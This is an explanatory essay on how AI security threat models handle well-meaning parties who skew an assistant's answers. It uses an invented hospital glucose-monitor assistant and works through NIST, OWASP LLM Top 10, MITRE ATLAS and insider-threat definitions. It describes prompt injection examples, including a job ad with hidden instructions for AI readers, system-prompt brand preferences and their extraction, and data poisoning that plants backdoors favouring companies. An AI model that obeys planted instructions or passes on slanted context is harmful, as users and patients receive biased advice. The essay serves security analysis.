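# Security threat models and well-meaning parties with a stake in how AI behaves

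## Who is a sincere but interested party, and why does good faith not settle the matter?

A threat model states what the people responsible for a system want to protect, from whom or what, and how harm could reach it. Most threat models in computer security start from an adversary, an actor the defenders assume is deliberately working against the system or the people it serves. This habit comes from dealing with fraud, sabotage and espionage, where someone does want the defence to fail.

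AI systems that answer questions in ordinary language take much of their behaviour from text that other people wrote. Some of those people are attackers, but many more are manufacturers describing their products, experts writing guidance, employees adjusting a company chatbot, developers deciding which answers to reward, or campaigners explaining a cause. A sincere but interested party is someone in this larger group who believes their influence on an AI system is right or harmless, and who also stands to gain from it through money, status or the success of a cause.

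### An invented hospital

An invented example helps explain the basic terms. A hospital runs an AI assistant that advises clinicians on continuous glucose monitors, small wearable sensors that track blood sugar in people with diabetes. The hospital stocks three, called A, B and C. A's sensor lasts longest, B costs least, and C works with the widest range of insulin pumps, so no single device suits every patient.

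A diabetes specialist on the staff is also a paid consultant for the company that makes A. She has disclosed the fee in the hospital's register of outside interests. She writes two pages of guidance on choosing a monitor and adds them to the hospital's document library, as senior staff are allowed to do. Every sentence is accurate, but the guidance discusses at length how long A's sensor lasts, gives B and C a line each, and leaves out price and pump compatibility. She thinks A is the best device for most patients and would say so without the fee. She also knows that the assistant draws on the library, and she hopes it will recommend A to her colleagues.

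The assistant runs on a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. Everything the model reads when it produces an answer is its context, which here has five parts:

- the system prompt, the standing instructions that the hospital wrote, for instance to recommend whatever best suits the patient;
- the user message, which is the clinician's question;
- retrieved documents, passages that a search program picks out of the library and pastes in beside the question;
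- tool results, which come back from other software, such as a database of what each insurer covers;
- stored memory, the notes the assistant keeps from earlier sessions.

The model receives all of this as one run of text, so a passage from the library can change the answer even though its author never gave the assistant an order. Context shaping means adding, removing or wording material in the context in a way that changes what the model says or does, and the specialist has tried to do this.

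The specialist is not one of the assistant's principals. A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions the system is meant to follow, within limits. Here the principals are the developer that trained the model, the hospital that operates the assistant, and the clinician who uses it. The patient, who will wear the device, is not a principal either. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that a threat could exploit or trigger. If the hospital has one, it lies in the assistant and the arrangements around it, not in the specialist's character. For example, the search program might stop after fetching one document on monitors.

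### Where intent enters the vocabulary

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security standards that federal agencies follow and many companies also use. NIST's *Glossary* collects the definitions from those documents, with a warning not to treat them as "official" or "preferred". It is useful because it shows different definitions of the same term side by side.

NIST's *vulnerability* entry has eighteen definitions. The most general comes from a guide to engineering secure systems: "A weakness that can be exploited or triggered to produce an adverse effect." Exploiting a weakness suggests a purpose, but a tired clerk or a power cut can trigger one. Several other definitions use the wording "intentionally exploit or accidentally trigger". A few mention only exploitation, which suggests a purposeful actor, but none of the eighteen uses the word "malicious".

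"Threat" is nearly as broad. Most definitions in NIST's entry for *threat* begin with "any circumstance or event" that could harm an organisation or individuals, which covers floods as well as burglars. Most then limit the means of harm to things such as unauthorised access, the destruction, disclosure or modification of information, and denial of service. The hospital guidance fits that list badly, because the specialist had permission to add her pages and did not destroy, disclose or alter anything.

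The word "attack" implies malice. The leading definition in NIST's *attack* entry is "malicious activity that attempts to collect, disrupt, deny, degrade, or destroy" information or the resources that hold it. CISA's *Explore Terms*, a glossary from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes an attacker as a party "acting with malicious intent". NIST's *adversary* entry is looser. It covers anyone who "conducts or has the intent to conduct detrimental activities". Read literally, the "or" would include a person who does damage without meaning to, but few practitioners read it that way. A threat need not involve malice, but threat modeling, the standard method for finding threats, tends to presume it. NIST's *threat modeling* entry describes an exercise that models "the attack and defense sides" of a system.

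NIST lists several definitions of "attack". One depends on unauthorised access and another on the effect on a computing resource, and neither mentions motive. But NIST's own risk assessment manual uses the definition that specifies malice, and it shows what follows when an organisation has to classify real people.

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* offers a sample taxonomy of four kinds of threat source: adversarial, accidental, structural and environmental. Structural sources are failures of equipment and software, and environmental ones are disasters and power cuts, so a person who influences a system has to be classed as adversarial or accidental. Adversarial sources include insiders, competitors, suppliers, partners and customers, and assessors rate them on capability, intent and targeting. Even the lowest rating for intent describes someone who "seeks to usurp, disrupt,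 or deface" the organisation's resources. Accidental sources are "erroneous actions taken by individuals" in the course of everyday work. The specialist fits neither category, because she doesn't want to disrupt anything and has made no error. Neither does a supplier who sends the hospital an honest, enthusiastic brochure, although the taxonomy lists suppliers only as adversaries.

The guide does invite organisations to adapt the taxonomy, so a hospital could add a row for her. It also treats vulnerabilities more broadly than it treats people, including weaknesses in governance and external relationships as well as software. It describes assessments that start from weaknesses or possible harms instead of threat sources, and recommends trying more than one starting point because a single one can bias the results, "causing some risks not to be identified".

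### Security, safety and the cases between them

A common rule in AI assigns intentional harm to security and unintentional harm to safety. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) state this rule most explicitly in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, where they call their definitions intent-based. They define AI safety as a system's property of avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes" and AI security as its property of withstanding "intentional attacks" by adversaries. They want a sharp distinction because the two problems need different tools, and they illustrate the point with a message that Alice sends to Bob.

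Noise on the line may garble Alice's message to Bob, so she attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob recomputes it to see whether the text has changed. A checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and computes a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, which works like a checksum but requires a secret key that Eve lacks.

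The illustration also shows what the rule leaves out. Suppose Alice copied her message word for word from an adviser who profits if Bob follows it. The checksum matches and the authentication code verifies, as they should, because Bob has received exactly what Alice sent. But the message is still slanted. Likewise, the hospital's library could be free of corrupted files and closed to intruders and still contain the specialist's guidance.

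The rule treats intention as a single thing, but people like the specialist intend to influence the system without intending any harm. The same is true of an employee who loosens a company chatbot's instructions so that it closes more customer complaints, thinking that customers like quick answers, and of a manufacturer that rewrites its web pages so that AI answer engines will recommend a product it is proud of. These people are not attackers, but what they did was not an accident either, since the system's answers changed in the direction they wanted. Lin and colleagues say an adversary may seek to cause harm, to disrupt operations or to "achieve unauthorized objectives", and the last of these could describe a well-meaning employee who goes around a rule. But their examples of adversaries are hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored actors and malicious insiders.

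Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, draw the boundary more tentatively. They separate the two fields partly by what each protects and partly by whether the threat is adversarial. Safety protects the outside world from the system, while security protects the system from malicious outsiders. They acknowledge a grey area between the two, and their example is the casual user who feeds a chatbot provocative input out of curiosity or for fun, as happened in 2016 with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. The specialist falls elsewhere in this grey area because, unlike that user, she intends no mischief and earns a fee.

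Whether a case is treated as an accident or an attack affects how people estimate the danger. Qi and colleagues point out that accidents have fairly stable frequencies, so safety engineers can count past failures and work out probabilities. Attackers, however, look for the weakest point. An attacker who controls the route to a fault may be able to trigger it every time, even if chance would trigger it only once in a million uses, so security engineers plan for the worst case.

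Neither averaging nor worst-case planning suits interested parties very well. Averaging over more of them does not cancel their bias, because everyone who consults for a product's maker is likely to lean towards that product. Worst-case planning overestimates the risk, because sincere people will not do what they regard as dishonest, a limit an attacker has no reason to observe.

### Five properties that "intent" runs together

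Much of the confusion comes from using "intent" to mean several things at once. An act is deliberate if the person means to change what the system does. It is malicious if the person wants someone to be harmed, interested if the person stands to gain, and deceptive if it works by hiding or misstating something. It is authorised if someone with the right to decide has permitted it.

| Property | Ordinary attacker | Careless employee | Sincere but interested party |
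|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | Yes | No; the change in the system is a side effect | Yes |
| Malicious | Yes | No | No |
| Interested | Usually | Seldom, beyond saving some effort | Yes, by definition |
| Deceptive | Usually | No | No, though the person may leave things out |
| Authorised | No | Usually for the access, often not for the particular act | Varies from case to case |

In an ordinary attack, the five answers occur together so regularly that nobody needs to ask for each one separately, but other cases combine them differently. A tester whom the hospital hires to send its staff fake emails acts deliberately, deceptively and for pay, but with full permission and no malice. A vandal may be malicious and gain nothing. Careless employees also differ from one another, and insider-threat frameworks divide them into finer categories.

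The specialist's case becomes difficult in the last two rows of the table. She deceives nobody about the facts or about her fee, which is on the register. But leaving out the price of B because she knew that including it would hurt A would be closer to deception than leaving it out because it never struck her as important, and her pages would read the same either way. She had permission to write for the library, but nobody gave her permission to set the hospital's policy on which monitor to recommend, and her pages may come close to setting it once the assistant relies on them. A single "yes" in the authorised row would hide that difference.

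Interest and authority are also easier to check than malice. Contracts and payments are evidence of interest, and policies and access records are evidence of authority, but investigators usually have to infer malice or its absence. If a definition depends on malice, they have to settle the hardest question before any other.

### Why sincerity does not remove skew

The best evidence that an interest can affect what even an honest expert writes comes from experiments on bargaining, which Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*. In the main design, pairs of participants read the same file of about 27 pages from a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Participants were randomly assigned to play the plaintiff or the defendant. Before bargaining, each participant privately guessed what a judge had awarded on the same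 file and received a small cash bonus if the guess was close. Each also named the settlement they thought a neutral third party would consider fair. Pairs who then failed to settle paid legal costs and took the judge's figure.

When participants learned their role before reading the file, the plaintiffs' guesses of the judge's award exceeded the defendants' by $18,555 on average, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When participants learned their role after reading, the gap was $6,936 and only 6% failed to settle. Both groups had the same evidence and incentives, so the larger gap arose during reading. Participants who already knew their role gave more weight to the facts that helped their side.

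Posturing is an unlikely explanation. The other side never saw the guesses, and a participant who deliberately skewed a guess lost a chance at the bonus, though the bonus was only a dollar and the stakes throughout were small.

In one follow-up, telling participants about the bias did little to reduce it. In another, the researchers had participants list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. Wanting to be fair, even when participants knew about the bias, helped less than a specific task that made them consider the facts they had neglected.

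Related work suggests that the effect is not limited to one lawsuit. In bargaining experiments, Thompson and Loewenstein's *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (1992) found that negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome also favoured their own side, and the size of this bias strongly predicted how long the resulting strikes lasted. Legal training does not seem to remove the bias. Stark and Milyavsky, who randomly assigned 468 law students from twelve US schools to represent one side or the other in a simulated injury case, note that earlier studies found self-serving judgements of fairness among both law students and practising lawyers.

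Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a field study of pay talks in Pennsylvania, which is the closest parallel to the specialist's two pages. The researchers asked teachers' unions and school boards to name comparable districts, and the unions listed districts with higher average salaries than the boards did. Every district on either list was real, so the slant came entirely from which districts each side chose. This evidence is weaker than the laboratory evidence because negotiators answering a survey may have been arguing their case.

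None of these studies concerns people writing reference material. Medicine offers much more evidence about that, from clinical trials funded by drug and device makers. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, pooled 75 papers comparing sponsored studies with others. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

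Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and drew favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions matched their results 0.83 times as often. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

Trials can pass every check on reviewers' standard list of possible flaws and still favour the company that paid for them. The list includes problems such as poor methods of assigning patients to treatments, losing track of patients, and reporting only some outcomes. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies on these points, and the sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment.

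Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, tested whether companies are simply good at picking drugs that work by finding psychiatric trials that compared the same drugs with one another under different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own maker had funded the trial. Observable features of the trials did not explain the difference, but publication bias, the tendency of unwelcome results to go unpublished, explained an important part of it. Oostrom adds that pre-registration, in which researchers publicly announce a trial before running it, may overcome this bias.

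The choice of comparison can have a similar effect before a trial begins. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials tested the sponsor's drug against a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. Readers of such trials get accurate information about the sponsor's drug but learn little about how it compares with other companies' drugs.

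Sponsorship can shape even the most influential research. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found results in the sponsor's favour in 279 of 303 trials with only industry funding (92.1%), and in about 80% of the 106 with mixed funding. These rates must be high partly because of how the sample was chosen, since successful trials attract citations.

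The trial evidence cannot show how many of the people involved were sincere, because it combines sponsors who surely tilted trials knowingly with researchers who believed what they wrote. In the lawsuit experiments, participants had little reason to say anything other than what they thought, and the skew still appeared. Together, the two bodies of work make it reasonable to expect a lean in the specialist's guidance even if she is honest. They cannot show how large the lean would be in her case or how much of it the assistant would pass on.

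### Disclosure, and a definition that turns on risk

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance and were paid more for estimating its value accurately. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers were paid more when the participant's estimate was accurate, and others when it was too high. Half of the advisers who were paid more for high estimates advised participants who knew about this incentive.

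Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $16 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had added, and they ended up worse off than estimators who didn't know. One explanation is that advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected. Another is that disclosure made them feel less guilty about exaggerating, since the estimators had fair warning.

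Some or all of these advisers inflated their numbers on purpose, so the experiment is weaker evidence about sincere people than about disclosure as a safeguard. It shows that someone who is told about an adviser's interest must still guess how much it slants the advice in order to correct for it. This is even harder at the hospital, because the specialist's fee is in a register that the assistant does not read, and the clinician sees a recommendation for monitor A, perhaps without opening the guidance behind it.

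Medical ethics has long had a way to discuss such arrangements without accusing anyone. In 2009 the US Institute of Medicine, now the National Academy of Medicine, defined a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement or actions concerning a primary one. The primary interest is usually the patient's welfare or the integrity of research. The secondary interest may be money, a career or a favour to a friend. Under this definition the specialist has a conflict from the day she signs the consulting contract, before she writes anything and regardless of what she sincerely believes about monitor A.

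The Institute judged how serious a conflict is by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. NIST measures risk by the same two quantities, likelihood and impact. But a conflict of interest is a fact about the specialist's position, while a vulnerability would be a fact about the assistant. The hospital could look for such a vulnerability by comparing the monitors the assistant recommends with and without her guidance in the library.

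## Do OWASP and MITRE ATLAS require an attacker who means harm?

A hospital that found such a difference in its assistant's recommendations would have to decide what to call it, and its security staff would probably consult one of two public references. The first is from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of the ten most serious risks in various kinds of software. One list covers applications built on large language models (LLMs), and a newer one covers AI agents, which use a model to carry out tasks with other software. The second is *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems, maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. OWASP's lists have no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from Respan,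 which sells AI testing.

The 2025 edition of OWASP's LLM list removed the attacker from its definition of prompt injection, although most of its examples still include one. ATLAS, by contrast, describes only what adversaries do.

### Prompt injection from 2023 to 2026

Prompt injection has come first in all three editions of the LLM list, but its definition has changed. In the 2023 wording of OWASP's *LLM01*, the vulnerability "occurs when an attacker manipulates" a language model through crafted inputs. In the next edition, published in November 2024 for 2025, it occurs when "user prompts alter the LLM's behavior or output in unintended ways" (OWASP, 2024).

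The rest of the 2025 entry shows that OWASP made the change deliberately. A direct injection comes from the user's own input, and an indirect one comes from outside material such as a website or a file. OWASP says that either can be intentional or unintentional, and it lists "incorrect or biased outputs" among the possible consequences.

OWASP describes intentional direct injection as "a malicious actor deliberately crafting a prompt to exploit the model" and unintentional direct injection as "a user inadvertently providing input that triggers unexpected behavior". Neither description fits someone who shapes a model's answers on purpose but means no harm. OWASP's definition of prompt injection still covers that person, because it depends only on the change in behaviour. But the two descriptions divide people into adversaries and people who make mistakes, much as NIST's risk assessment guide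 does.

In OWASP's example of unintentional injection, a company puts an instruction in a job description to identify applications written with AI. An applicant who doesn't know about the instruction uses a language model to improve a CV and triggers the detection.

OWASP calls this unintentional because the applicant had no idea what would happen, but that label describes only the applicant. The company deliberately wrote text for other people's AI systems to obey, did not tell the people using those systems, and expected to benefit by spotting applications it did not want. It presumably meant no harm, and many employers would call the trick fair. Apart from the concealment, the company looks very much like a sincere but interested party.

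In another OWASP scenario, which is closer to the hospital case, an attacker changes a document in a collection that an application searches, and "malicious instructions" in the document produce misleading results. The diabetes specialist's guidance reaches the model by the same route, but she had permission to write in the library and her pages contain no instructions.

Two of the defences in the 2025 entry would do little about pages like hers. OWASP advises developers to separate untrusted external content and mark it clearly, but a hospital would normally treat its own library as internal and trusted. OWASP also suggests checking whether the retrieved text is relevant, whether the answer is grounded in it, and whether the answer addresses the question. An answer drawn faithfully from accurate but lopsided guidance can pass all three checks.

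The third edition, dated August 3, 2026 (OWASP, 2026), still defines prompt injection without mentioning an attacker, but more specifically, as input that alters the model's behaviour in ways "the application developer did not intend". The input may come from a legitimate user or a malicious actor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. It can also arrive through retrieved documents, tool output, images or stored memory. Respan adds that indirect injection covers outside content that the user "neither wrote nor saw".

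The weakness in language models is the same whoever wrote the text and whatever they wanted, which is a technical reason to leave motive out. A programmer can send a database its commands and its data separately, so that the data is never run as a command. Respan notes that OWASP, in its 2026 entry, finds no clean equivalent for language models, which receive instructions, questions and documents as a single stream.

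The AI Exchange, a separate OWASP project, takes a different approach. It includes prompt injection among "input threats", which OWASP's *Input threats* defines as cases where an attacker crafts inputs to a deployed AI system "to achieve malicious goals". The job description would count as prompt injection in OWASP's LLM list but would be hard to fit under the AI Exchange's definition.

### What if the developer is the interested party?

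Someone applying the 2026 definition needs to know what the application developer intended, but not why a person supplied an input. The application developer is whoever built the product on top of the model. For the hospital's assistant, that could be the hospital itself or a software supplier.

Suppose the company that makes monitor A also supplied the assistant, and wrote a line in the system prompt telling it to put A first whenever several monitors would be suitable. The company believes A is the best device. The assistant then favours A as its developer intended, so there has been no prompt injection.

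Suppose a clinician suspects a preference of this kind, tells the assistant to disregard any brand it has been told to favour, and gets an even comparison of the three monitors. The clinician's request has changed the assistant's behaviour in a way the developer did not intend, so under a literal reading of the definition, that request is the injection.

The 2026 entry on hidden context exposure has a similar slant. Respan describes it as covering the unauthorised extraction of instructions and other material that users are not supposed to see. A clinician who got the assistant to reveal the line about monitor A would be extracting hidden context. OWASP treats such a leak as a security matter only if it exposes secrets, trust boundaries or policy logic that would materially help an attacker, so a brand preference might not qualify. OWASP also advises developers never to treat the system prompt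 as a secret. None of the ten entries is devoted to a hidden instruction that works against the user, though the entry on misinformation might apply if the instruction made the answers misleading.

OWASP addresses the list to developers, software architects and security teams, so it makes sense to use the developer's intention as the standard. These readers control the application and need something fixed to compare its behaviour with. Users' wishes would be a poor standard because users want different things, and some want the model to misbehave. But the test cannot detect a bias the developer intended.

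Even an impartial developer's intentions may not be specific enough to settle a case. The hospital connected the library so that staff guidance would influence the assistant, and it also told the assistant to recommend whatever best suits the patient. But it may never have considered whether one consultant's two pages should decide most of the recommendations.

OWASP sometimes treats a supplier's own decisions as the source of a problem. Its 2025 entry on supply chains describes a company that changes its terms so that customers' data is used to train models unless they opt out. The model then memorises sensitive data. OWASP lists this case among its "sample attack scenarios", although no attacker appears in it and the company is acting in its own interest.

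That scenario concerns a loss of privacy, not a slant in the model's answers. The same entry also describes a slant, but there an attacker poisons public datasets to help create a back door, a hidden behaviour built into a model, that "subtly favors certain companies in different markets". The scenario doesn't cover a company that achieves the same effect openly through its own published material.

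### Poisoning, misinformation and excessive agency

According to OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, poisoning occurs when data "is manipulated to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors, or biases". The definition does not specify who manipulates the data. It implies a purpose, but that could be to introduce a bias that someone sincerely thinks is justified. The data may be training material or "embedding" data, which is text converted into numbers so that a search program can match documents to questions. The entry could therefore apply to a library like the hospital's.

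OWASP's five common examples of poisoning vary in the same way. Two involve malicious actors or attackers. The other three are users unknowingly putting sensitive information into a system, unverified training data, and a lack of restrictions on what a model can take in.

In one poisoning scenario, "a malicious actor or competitor" creates falsified documents for training. The "or" suggests that a competitor, who certainly has a stake in how the model behaves, need not be malicious. But the documents still have to be false, so the scenario would not cover someone who published accurate documents that left out inconvenient facts.

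Summaries of the 2026 entry differ on whether poisoning needs an attacker. Respan says poisoning can happen anywhere an application takes in, transforms, retrieves or reuses data, and does not specify who causes it. *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, from the hacking-training company HackerDNA, summarises the entry as "An adversary corrupts data or model artifacts". A security team working from HackerDNA's summary would have little reason to examine a colleague's contribution.

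Misinformation does not need an attacker. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* covers cases where a model produces "false or misleading information that appears credible". The causes include hallucination, biases from training data and incomplete information. In one scenario, a company offers a chatbot for medical diagnosis without making sure it is accurate enough. Patients are harmed and the company loses a lawsuit. OWASP comments that the breakdown "did not require a malicious attacker".

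Infosecurity Magazine reports that the 2026 edition extends misinformation to output that is "incorrect, incomplete, unsupported, or misleading" and credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. Including incomplete output makes the entry more relevant to interested parties, because leaving out a competitor's advantages can bias an answer even when every sentence in it is true.

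The recommended remedies are less helpful against this kind of influence. OWASP's first suggestion in 2025 was to have the model retrieve "relevant and verified information from trusted external databases", and the 2026 edition again recommends grounding answers in authoritative sources. This corrects the model's errors when the source is right. In the hospital, the authoritative source is the library, which includes the specialist's guidance.

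Excessive agency is the entry that depends least on anyone's motives. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to faulty output, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The trigger can be a badly designed but benign prompt as well as a prompt injection. Whoever triggers the problem, its root cause is that the system has more functions, more permissions, or more freedom to act without approval than its task requires.

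The 2026 edition relies heavily on limits of this kind. HackerDNA quotes the project leads telling developers to "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to make sure that nothing important breaks when someone does fool it. Such limits apply equally to attackers and colleagues, but they offer less protection when the harm lies in the advice itself. One of OWASP's examples is an agent that uses a product database to recommend purchases and might need only read-only access to the products table. That restriction would protect the records but would not affect which product the agent recommended.

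Although most of the 2025 definitions leave out the attacker, the scenarios that illustrate them usually include one.

| Entry in the 2025 list | Actor in the definition | What has to happen | Scenarios with an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A user, with no motive specified | The model's behaviour or output changes in unintended ways | 6 of the first 8 |
| Data and model poisoning | None | Manipulated data introduces vulnerabilities, back doors or biases | 4 of 5, counting the "malicious actor or competitor" |
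| Misinformation | None | The model gives false or misleading information that appears credible | 1 of 2 |
| Excessive agency | None | The system can take damaging actions after faulty output | 1 of 1 |

A reader who learns the list mainly from its scenarios could easily come away thinking that every entry requires an attacker.

OWASP introduced a separate list for AI agents in December 2025. According to Respan, the LLM list covers a model that is one component of an application, and the agentic list covers a model that acts, with tools to call and memory that carries over between sessions. The agentic list includes goal hijack, in which an agent ends up pursuing something other than its assigned goal, and "Memory & Context Poisoning". These names alone are weak evidence of whether good faith would rule a case out, because "injection" sounds just as hostile and OWASP defines it without an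 attacker.

The LLM list also covers memory. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* points out that an injection in an assistant's stored memory or document collection affects every later session that reads from it. Honest text persists in the same way, so if the specialist's pages skew the assistant's answers, they will do so for every clinician who asks about monitors until someone revises the library.

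### How the 2026 ranking combined votes with incidents

OWASP based its 2025 rankings on brainstorming, voting and feedback from people who work on the security of LLM applications, so they show which risks practitioners worry about. The 2026 rankings also reflect 7,714 recorded incidents, which the project collected from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI.

Automated classifiers then processed the records, and 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail to sort, the project's co-chair Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs. The community vote counted for 75% of the final ranking and the incidents for 25%. According to Respan, OWASP kept the incident share low so that one year of imperfect data could not overturn the practitioners' judgement. That share was still enough to move an entry several places.

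Some risks had strong support from both votes and incidents. Among them, sensitive information disclosure stayed in second place and excessive agency rose from sixth to third.

Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, says that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. Invicti reports that OWASP calls this a "defense effect". The explanation is plausible, but the count could also be low because injections are hard to detect or less common than practitioners believe.

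Misinformation had the opposite result, ranking near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record. That gap was the widest of any entry. Misinformation finished seventh, up from ninth. Respan reports that the project leads asked readers to take more time over this entry in particular.

The contrast suggests that security practitioners may underestimate harm that happens without an attacker. They gave the top rank to a risk they usually meet as an attack and a low rank to one that needs no attacker. But the incident record has its own biases. A database of AI harms will contain many wrong answers, while vulnerability databases mostly collect flaws in particular products, so the proportions in the combined record depend partly on how many cases came from each.

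Neither kind of database is likely to contain many cases like the specialist's. Nobody broke into anything, her guidance contains no false statement, and a clinician who received a reasonable-sounding recommendation for monitor A would see nothing to report.

### ATLAS and what the adversary is trying to do

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. MITRE organizes it by tactics, the attacker's immediate aims, and techniques, the ways of achieving them. For example, stealing information is a tactic, and each way of getting it out of a system is a technique. Case studies show how techniques were combined in particular incidents or exercises.

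The 2026.07 release has sixteen tactics, and each one's description begins "The adversary is". Fourteen continue with "trying to" and a goal, such as gaining access, avoiding detection or stealing passwords. The other two are AI Model Access, where the adversary is "attempting" to gain access to a model, and AI Attack Staging, where the adversary is "leveraging" knowledge of the target to tailor an attack.

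These two are also the only tactics for which MITRE lists no counterpart in ATT&CK, its older, general catalogue of attacks on computer systems. This suggests that much of the adversary wording came from ATT&CK along with the tactics. MITRE may never have considered whether that wording suited AI systems whose behaviour depends on text from many ordinary contributors.

The adversary's aims also determine what belongs in the ATLAS catalogue. Its techniques include searching journals and conference proceedings for research by the target organisation and reading the organisation's technical blogs. Students, journalists and job applicants do the same things. These acts count as techniques only because an adversary can use the results to prepare an attack.

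The same applies to LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) and AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080), the two ATLAS techniques most relevant to context shaping. Both belong to a catalogue of techniques that serve an adversary's aims. If a well-meaning employee changed an agent's context in the same way as an attacker might, with the same result, a strict reader of ATLAS would not count it as either technique. The same reader could count it as prompt injection under OWASP's 2025 definition if the change in behaviour was unintended.

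Most of the tactics cover actions that an authorised contributor doesn't need to take. The specialist can add a document to the library without stealing a password, raising her level of access or evading detection software. The exception is Impact, the tactic of manipulating, disrupting or destroying systems and data. MITRE notes that an organisation's processes sometimes appear normal even though adversaries have changed them to serve their own ends. If we replace the adversaries with a supplier, this could describe an assistant that quietly favours one company's monitor.

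ATLAS can also make an ambiguous incident look like a deliberate attack. OWASP's poisoning entry links to an ATLAS case study about Tay, the chatbot that Qi and colleagues placed in the grey area between safety and security. The case study is titled "Tay Poisoning", which labels the incident an attack without acknowledging that uncertainty.

Each technique also has a maturity label: Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. As the names suggest, the labels range from what an attacker could do to what attackers have done. MITRE labels searching journals Feasible, searching preprint repositories Demonstrated, and acquiring an organisation's public AI models or data Realized. A label can help defenders decide which attacks to prepare for first, but it does not indicate how much harm a technique causes or how often people without hostile aims do the same thing.

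Many organisations use the two references together. OWASP says the 2026 edition of its LLM list maps entries to ATLAS, and Respan attaches identifiers from both to the problems its tests find. A security team that starts with an OWASP entry requiring no attacker can therefore end up using an ATLAS label that assumes one. Microsoft has applied ATLAS labels to the conduct of ordinary companies.

### Why build a catalogue around an adversary?

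NIST starts from the same assumption in AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The 2025 edition sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The specialist's knowledge and capabilities would be easy to classify, since she knows that the assistant reads the library and she can add documents to it. Her goal would be harder to classify, because she wants patients to get the best monitor, as the hospital does, and believes that monitor is usually A.

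The adversary framing is useful to defenders because attackers have to get through a series of steps, and knowing the steps helps defenders predict the next one. An intruder who has just gained access will probably look around, collect something valuable and try to get it out, so a defender who notices the intrusion can watch for those steps. The specialist adds her pages and goes back to her patients, so defenders have no similar series of steps to predict.

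Attackers also look for ways around defences. If the hospital blocked one route into the library, an attacker would try another, so it makes sense to test the system with simulated attacks that also switch routes when blocked. But a sincere colleague who learned that her guidance needed a second reviewer would probably send it to one.

A catalogue that included well-meaning contributors would also be harder to use. Almost every edit to a shared library changes some answer an assistant might give, and an alert for each one would make the few important alerts hard to find. Staff might reasonably object to finding their names in a system for tracking adversaries, and some would stop contributing, which would leave the assistant with less expert guidance.

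ATLAS is limited to adversarial threats, as the word "adversarial" in its full name indicates, and its tactics consistently stay within that scope. Leaving out well-meaning parties is therefore not a defect.

The limit becomes a problem when an organisation uses ATLAS as a complete list of what could go wrong. Assessors who discard every concern that doesn't match an ATLAS technique will discard influence by authorised, well-meaning people without assessing whether it is harmful.

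## What do insider-threat frameworks say about people who mean no harm?

Security teams also have guidance on insider threats, meaning employees, contractors and former staff who harm the organisation that trusted them. Unlike ATLAS, this guidance explicitly includes people without hostile aims, so a hospital that couldn't fit its diabetes specialist into a catalogue of attacks might expect the specialist to fit here.

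### From malicious insiders to unintentional ones

CERT, a security group in Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, wrote one of the standard definitions of "insider threat," and it started from malice. Version 3 of CERT's guide to the subject explained the term by defining a malicious insider.

*Decoding Insider Threat*, from the security training company SANS, quotes an early version of the definition. It described a malicious insider as a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who had authorised access and "intentionally exceeded or misused that access" in a way that damaged the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the organisation's information. The last sentence added that insider threats could also be unintentional.

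According to the software company BMC, CERT combined malicious and unintentional insider threats into a single definition in March 2017. It defined an insider threat as the potential for someone with past or present authorised access to do something with it that might hurt the organisation, "either maliciously or unintentionally". CERT wanted a short definition that matched existing definitions of "threat", covered every kind of insider and included physical harm. Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) uses the same wording.

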